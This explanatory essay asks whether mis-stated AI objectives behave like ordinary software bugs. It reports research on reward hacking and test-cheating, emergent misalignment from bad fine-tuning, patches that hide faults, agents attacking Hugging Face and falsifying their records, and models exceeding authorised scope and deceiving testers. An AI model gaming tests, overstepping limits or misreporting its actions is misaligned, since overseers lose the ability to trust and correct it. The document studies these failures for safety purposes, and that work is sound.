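Brooks doubted that anyone would prove much about large AI systems, because engineers can prove so little even about a 1,000-line program. He was too pessimistic about small programs. In 2009, eight years before his essay, Gerwin Klein and twelve colleagues published a proof covering seL4, a kernel (the core program of an operating system) that is several thousand lines long. Russell and colleagues describe it as a complete general-purpose kernel, mathematically checked against a formal specification,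 with a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

The proof shows that the code meets the specification under certain assumptions. Brooks was talking about hackers, who look for places where those assumptions fail, so he had a point. The proof also cannot show that the specification is what people want. For a kernel this gap is fairly small, because much of what people want from one can be written down exactly, such as that one program must not read another's memory without permission. Nobody can write down exactly what they want from a personal assistant.

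Brooks was closer to the truth about systems that learn. Russell and colleagues conceded that the statistical guarantees for such systems mostly hold under unrealistic conditions, and even then require far too much data to be useful. They thought much work remained before anyone could be confident that a learning agent would meet its design criteria in realistic settings.

The theorems about off switches have the same "if φ, then ψ" form as the seL4 proof, and most later work has focused on stating φ more carefully. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an agent unsure of its reward will shut down when it should. Two are that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Both would soon fail in a home where a busy parent uses a robot.

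The theorem's largest assumption is that the machine is already trying to serve the human's interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem and offers a method for converting any goal into one that accepts updates, so designers would not have to get the goal right first. The method does not itself ensure that people know enough to ask for a shutdown, or that shutting down does no damage. Both depend on the original goal, which designers still have to state.

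*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate objectives is enough to keep a machine correctable in a one-step version of the game, even when the human and the machine know different things. Under its formal definition, an off switch works if, whenever the machine waits and the human says stop, the world ends up in one of the states that count as shut down. Someone has to list those states, and a machine that had left a copy of itself running elsewhere might satisfy a careless list.

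All these results assume a machine that has an objective and calculates how to pursue it. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such a calculation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers whether real machines will resemble the robot that is unsure of its objective or the one that treats it as settled. It conjectures that settled goals are the normal case, offering reasons rather than a theorem, and acknowledges rival conjectures. Its answer also depends on whether the habits that training selects for carry over to situations the machine has not met.

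## What trained systems have done with mis-stated objectives

Theorems aside, researchers have watched since 2016 what real systems do when training rewards the wrong thing, and they can ask whether the resulting fault behaves like the ones engineers repair every day. An ordinary bug has four marks, and the route planner's mix-up of miles and kilometres has all of them:

1. **Somebody can locate it.** A programmer can point to the faulty line.
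2. **It recurs under the same conditions.** The planner gets the same region wrong every time, so a tester can reproduce the error.
3. **A patch removes it.** Once a programmer corrects the line, the error is gone everywhere, including on roads that nobody tested.
4. **Its effects stay local.** The planner returns slow routes in one region and goes on working elsewhere.

Some real bugs lack one of these marks. A fault that depends on timing may appear once a month, and one bad line can bring down a telephone network. A mis-stated objective is not a bug in the strict sense. But if mis-stated objectives usually have the four marks, engineers can test for and repair them much as they do bugs, and the engineering reading is right in practice.

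### The cleaning robot and the boat

Within a year of Dietterich and Horvitz's Viewpoint, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the problem in similar terms. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and sorted them by where the process went wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, or know the right one but find it impractical to check the system against it often. The objective may also be right while the system learns from too little or badly chosen data.

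*Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (2018) placed this account alongside Dietterich and Horvitz's remark that people had failed to instruct the system correctly. The two are similar, but Amodei and colleagues attribute the mistake to the designer who writes the objective, not to a passenger who words a request badly.

The main example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an office cleaning robot. If its designers reward it only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. They can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything the robot might damage. Penalising all change to the surroundings would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing things too. Weld and Etzioni avoided this difficulty in 1994 only by assuming that nothing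 except their software agent changes the world.

The same robot could also engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training or test measure without doing the intended task. If its designers reward it for an office free of messes, it might disable its vision so that it finds no messes.

Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers could study accidents without discussing superintelligent agents with wrong objectives, and that such discussion could become needlessly speculative. They also expected the problems to matter more as AI became more capable.

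That December, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

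Google DeepMind (2020) later classed the boat's targets as a shaping reward, which rewards steps towards a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward adds points for progress and subtracts them when the agent loses ground. Under that scheme, a boat that went in a circle would gain no points overall, because it would end where it began.

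The boat's behaviour has all four marks of a bug. Anyone who reads the scoring rule can see the fault, the rule rewards circling in every run, a better rule removes the incentive, and the damage stayed within the game. OpenAI complained that the behaviour broke the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable. It suggested letting the agent imitate human players, asking people to rate its attempts, or having it infer a common-sense objective from many similar games. It warned that an agent using the last approach might learn from racing games that leaving the road does little harm, and apply that lesson where it does serious harm.

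### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues ran an experiment whose results look much less like a bug. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

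The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer. The controls matter more than either figure. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

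Betley's team used bad examples on purpose, which a company would be unlikely to do, but a faulty scoring rule could have the same effect by accident. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a score for each answer but no example to copy. When the grader gave high scores to wrong answers about health, law, car repair or code, significant misalignment appeared in many of these domains. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

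Bad training in one subject changed the model's behavior in others, so a tester who checked only the code would have missed most of the damage.

Wang and colleagues did better at locating the fault. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare the features before and after the bad training. Ten of the 2.1 million features had the strongest control over the misbehaviour. The most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the normal GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer.

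Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it reads. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to hand over insecure code without saying so, so training on such code makes the model more likely to imitate a villain on other subjects too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

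So researchers can locate the fault in a sense, but they find a character that the model learned from a great deal of ordinary writing. No programmer wrote it, and nobody can delete it like a line of code. Wang and colleagues also admit that their search was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

Misalignment recurs only sometimes when a model is retrained. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of a run. Two models became misaligned in both runs, three in only one, and the other seven in neither. The two that became misaligned both times each had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and misalignment was generally stronger in larger models.

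Schreiber and Goldstein give the best evidence for the engineering reading. In their insecure-code runs, the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. Seven runs ended in misalignment, and in five of them, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. They concluded that emergent misalignment is "an avoidable training artifact". With reckless medical advice, however, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early never avoided it at that level of skill. This is less surprising given that reckless medical advice is itself close to what their test counts as misaligned.

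Engineers may also get some warning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a signal, measured only on coding tasks, that began to rise about 45 training steps before harmful answers became more common on other tasks.

### When cheating on tests spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of mis-stated objectives in a setting closer to commercial practice. Companies train coding models by reinforcement learning on problems with automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned such tricks also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people, reason about harmful goals and fake good behaviour.

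Jose and Stastny repeated the central experiment on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and their prompt hinted at ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time by the end of training. As the cheating took hold, they became markedly worse on a combined score that included whether a model would blackmail someone to prevent monitoring or frame a colleague. Models trained on a version without the loopholes did not become worse on this score.

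That control supports the engineering reading, because fixing the tests removed the problem. Inoculation prompting, the remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues found most reliable, also supports it. The trainers add an instruction saying that cheating is acceptable in this setting. In Jose and Stastny's version, the models kept cheating, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

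The instruction helped even though the tests were still wrong and the models still exploited them, so the scoring rule alone cannot explain the difference. The instruction seems to change what a model learns from cheating. A model that cheats against its instructions may become more like a character who cheats, while one with permission may learn only how to exploit the tests. If so, an engineer who studies only the objective will miss part of the cause.

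The remedy is also not fully dependable. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it. Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect before reinforcement learning, by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model accepted this by every direct test. It spoke well of cheating, kept to its view under hostile questioning and approved of its own tricks. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 against their 0.25 to 0.36.

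In 2025, Wang and colleagues had found a milder spread of misalignment. Their model, which learned to cheat on real coding tasks, scored 0% on their main test, but it deceived people more often and did more to undermine oversight. How much misalignment researchers find evidently depends on the model and on what they measure.

### Patches that hide the fault

Wang and colleagues reported that a few hundred good examples were enough to repair a misaligned model. After training on 120 samples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers on their test. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

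Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, asked whether such patches remove the fault or only hide it. They studied three: mixing good examples in with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three worked on the usual questions. The researchers then changed the questions slightly to resemble the bad training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes were harmful, then asked about a boring fishing trip instead of a boring road trip. In another, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation in the training data, then asked for answers formatted like code.

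| Model and training | Harmful answers, ordinary questions | Harmful answers, questions resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% harmful recipes | 0% | 8.7% (fishing-trip question) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

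Training on good examples afterwards did no better. Even after 10,000 of them, models that looked fine on the standard questions gave harmful answers when the prompt suggested code. After inoculation, prompts similar in form to the inoculating instruction could bring out the misbehaviour, even when their meaning was the opposite. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had already reported that models still learned the unwanted behaviour, and that telling them they were evil easily brought it out again.

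The patch mark fails here because the tester knows only that the fault no longer appears in answers to the questions she asked, whereas the programmer in the miles and kilometres example knows why the corrected line works everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies are worth using, since they usually make the misbehaviour rarer even on the awkward questions, though they concede that their experiments are small and artificial. Inoculation also left less misbehaviour behind under conditions closer to Anthropic's real training. But companies always mix any bad data that slips in with much more good data, which is the condition that produced the hidden fault.

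### Measuring a model that cheats

Commercial models show reward hacking even when nobody has deliberately introduced it. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

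According to METR (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. It counts as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
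|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so some of the fault may lie with the test. That favours the engineering reading, since better tasks would leave less to exploit. But the time horizon is a proxy for ability, and the model's cheating distorted it, a problem engineers don't face when they measure a bridge.

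METR was more interested in the model's ability than in its intentions, and it did not think the model could automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve what METR published, though METR says it changed no conclusions because of that review.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began during a test of hacking ability. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Press accounts had said more simply that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

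Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit did not allow a solution. While looking for a way to pass anyway, the agents discovered that they could communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Within hours the agents had found a general way to produce the answer the scorer checked for. They did not rely on it, because they expected the scorer to read their records and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. Most of the work on the message board therefore went into defeating a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built.

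The boat did exactly what its scoring rule rewarded, while the agents acted on their own theory of how someone would judge them. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents that already expected disqualification had little to lose by this, but it still fits poorly with the view that a trained system simply maximises its score. A trained system may acquire aims other than its training objective, so perhaps training had given them a more general habit of getting past obstacles, though METR's evidence cannot show whether it did.

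The tasks were impossible, the isolation was incomplete, and the scorer was easy to fool. Fixing these ordinary engineering failures would probably have prevented this attack. But its effects reached another company's servers, and some agents researched how to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it examined. The off-switch game assumes that the person knows what the robot is proposing to do, and falsified records could leave a person without that knowledge.

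METR's account is limited because its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, some relevant activity was missing from their data, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

### Understanding a rule and following it

In his answer to the paperclip story, Brooks assumed that if a machine understands the harm it does, that understanding will control its behaviour. But recent systems have sometimes recognised a limit and crossed it anyway.

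According to METR, agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute saw the same pattern in a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, when it tested the model in simulated computer networks before release. In some tests the institute explicitly told the model that anything not listed was off limits. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and carried it out anyway, writing that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

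It completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of these simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. The more capable models were not less likely to complete an attack, though three models are too few to show a trend.

Brooks could fairly reply that a model which calls its attack harmless has not understood the harm, and that nobody in these tests was subverting society. The institute also ran them without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation. Even so, the model knew the limits and still exceeded them. Jose and Stastny's experiment also suggests that a model's written reasoning may not be a complete record of what drives it. By every test they gave it, their model seemed to sincerely hold the approved view of cheating, but holding that view did not protect it from what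 it learned next.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It did not always describe its actions accurately, and it tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

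Testers found a defect and OpenAI held the product back, which is good engineering. But OpenAI did not yet know what had caused the defect and planned to investigate, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. The new model had also become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up early. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. If the two problems have a common source, a fix for laziness can make the model more likely to exceed that scope, and the designers have to balance the two as the airport car's designers balance speed against risk.

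The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to investigate the root causes of such incidents, including how training produced the motives behind them. METR would prefer that independent researchers do the work, or at least review it.

OpenAI could hold GPT-6.1 Astra back because its faults showed up in tests. METR had made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. That model misbehaved fairly openly, which reassured METR because it suggested that worse tendencies would also come to light. METR credited OpenAI with not training the model to keep its written reasoning looking clean, since that would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions. METR added that it could become more worried about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.
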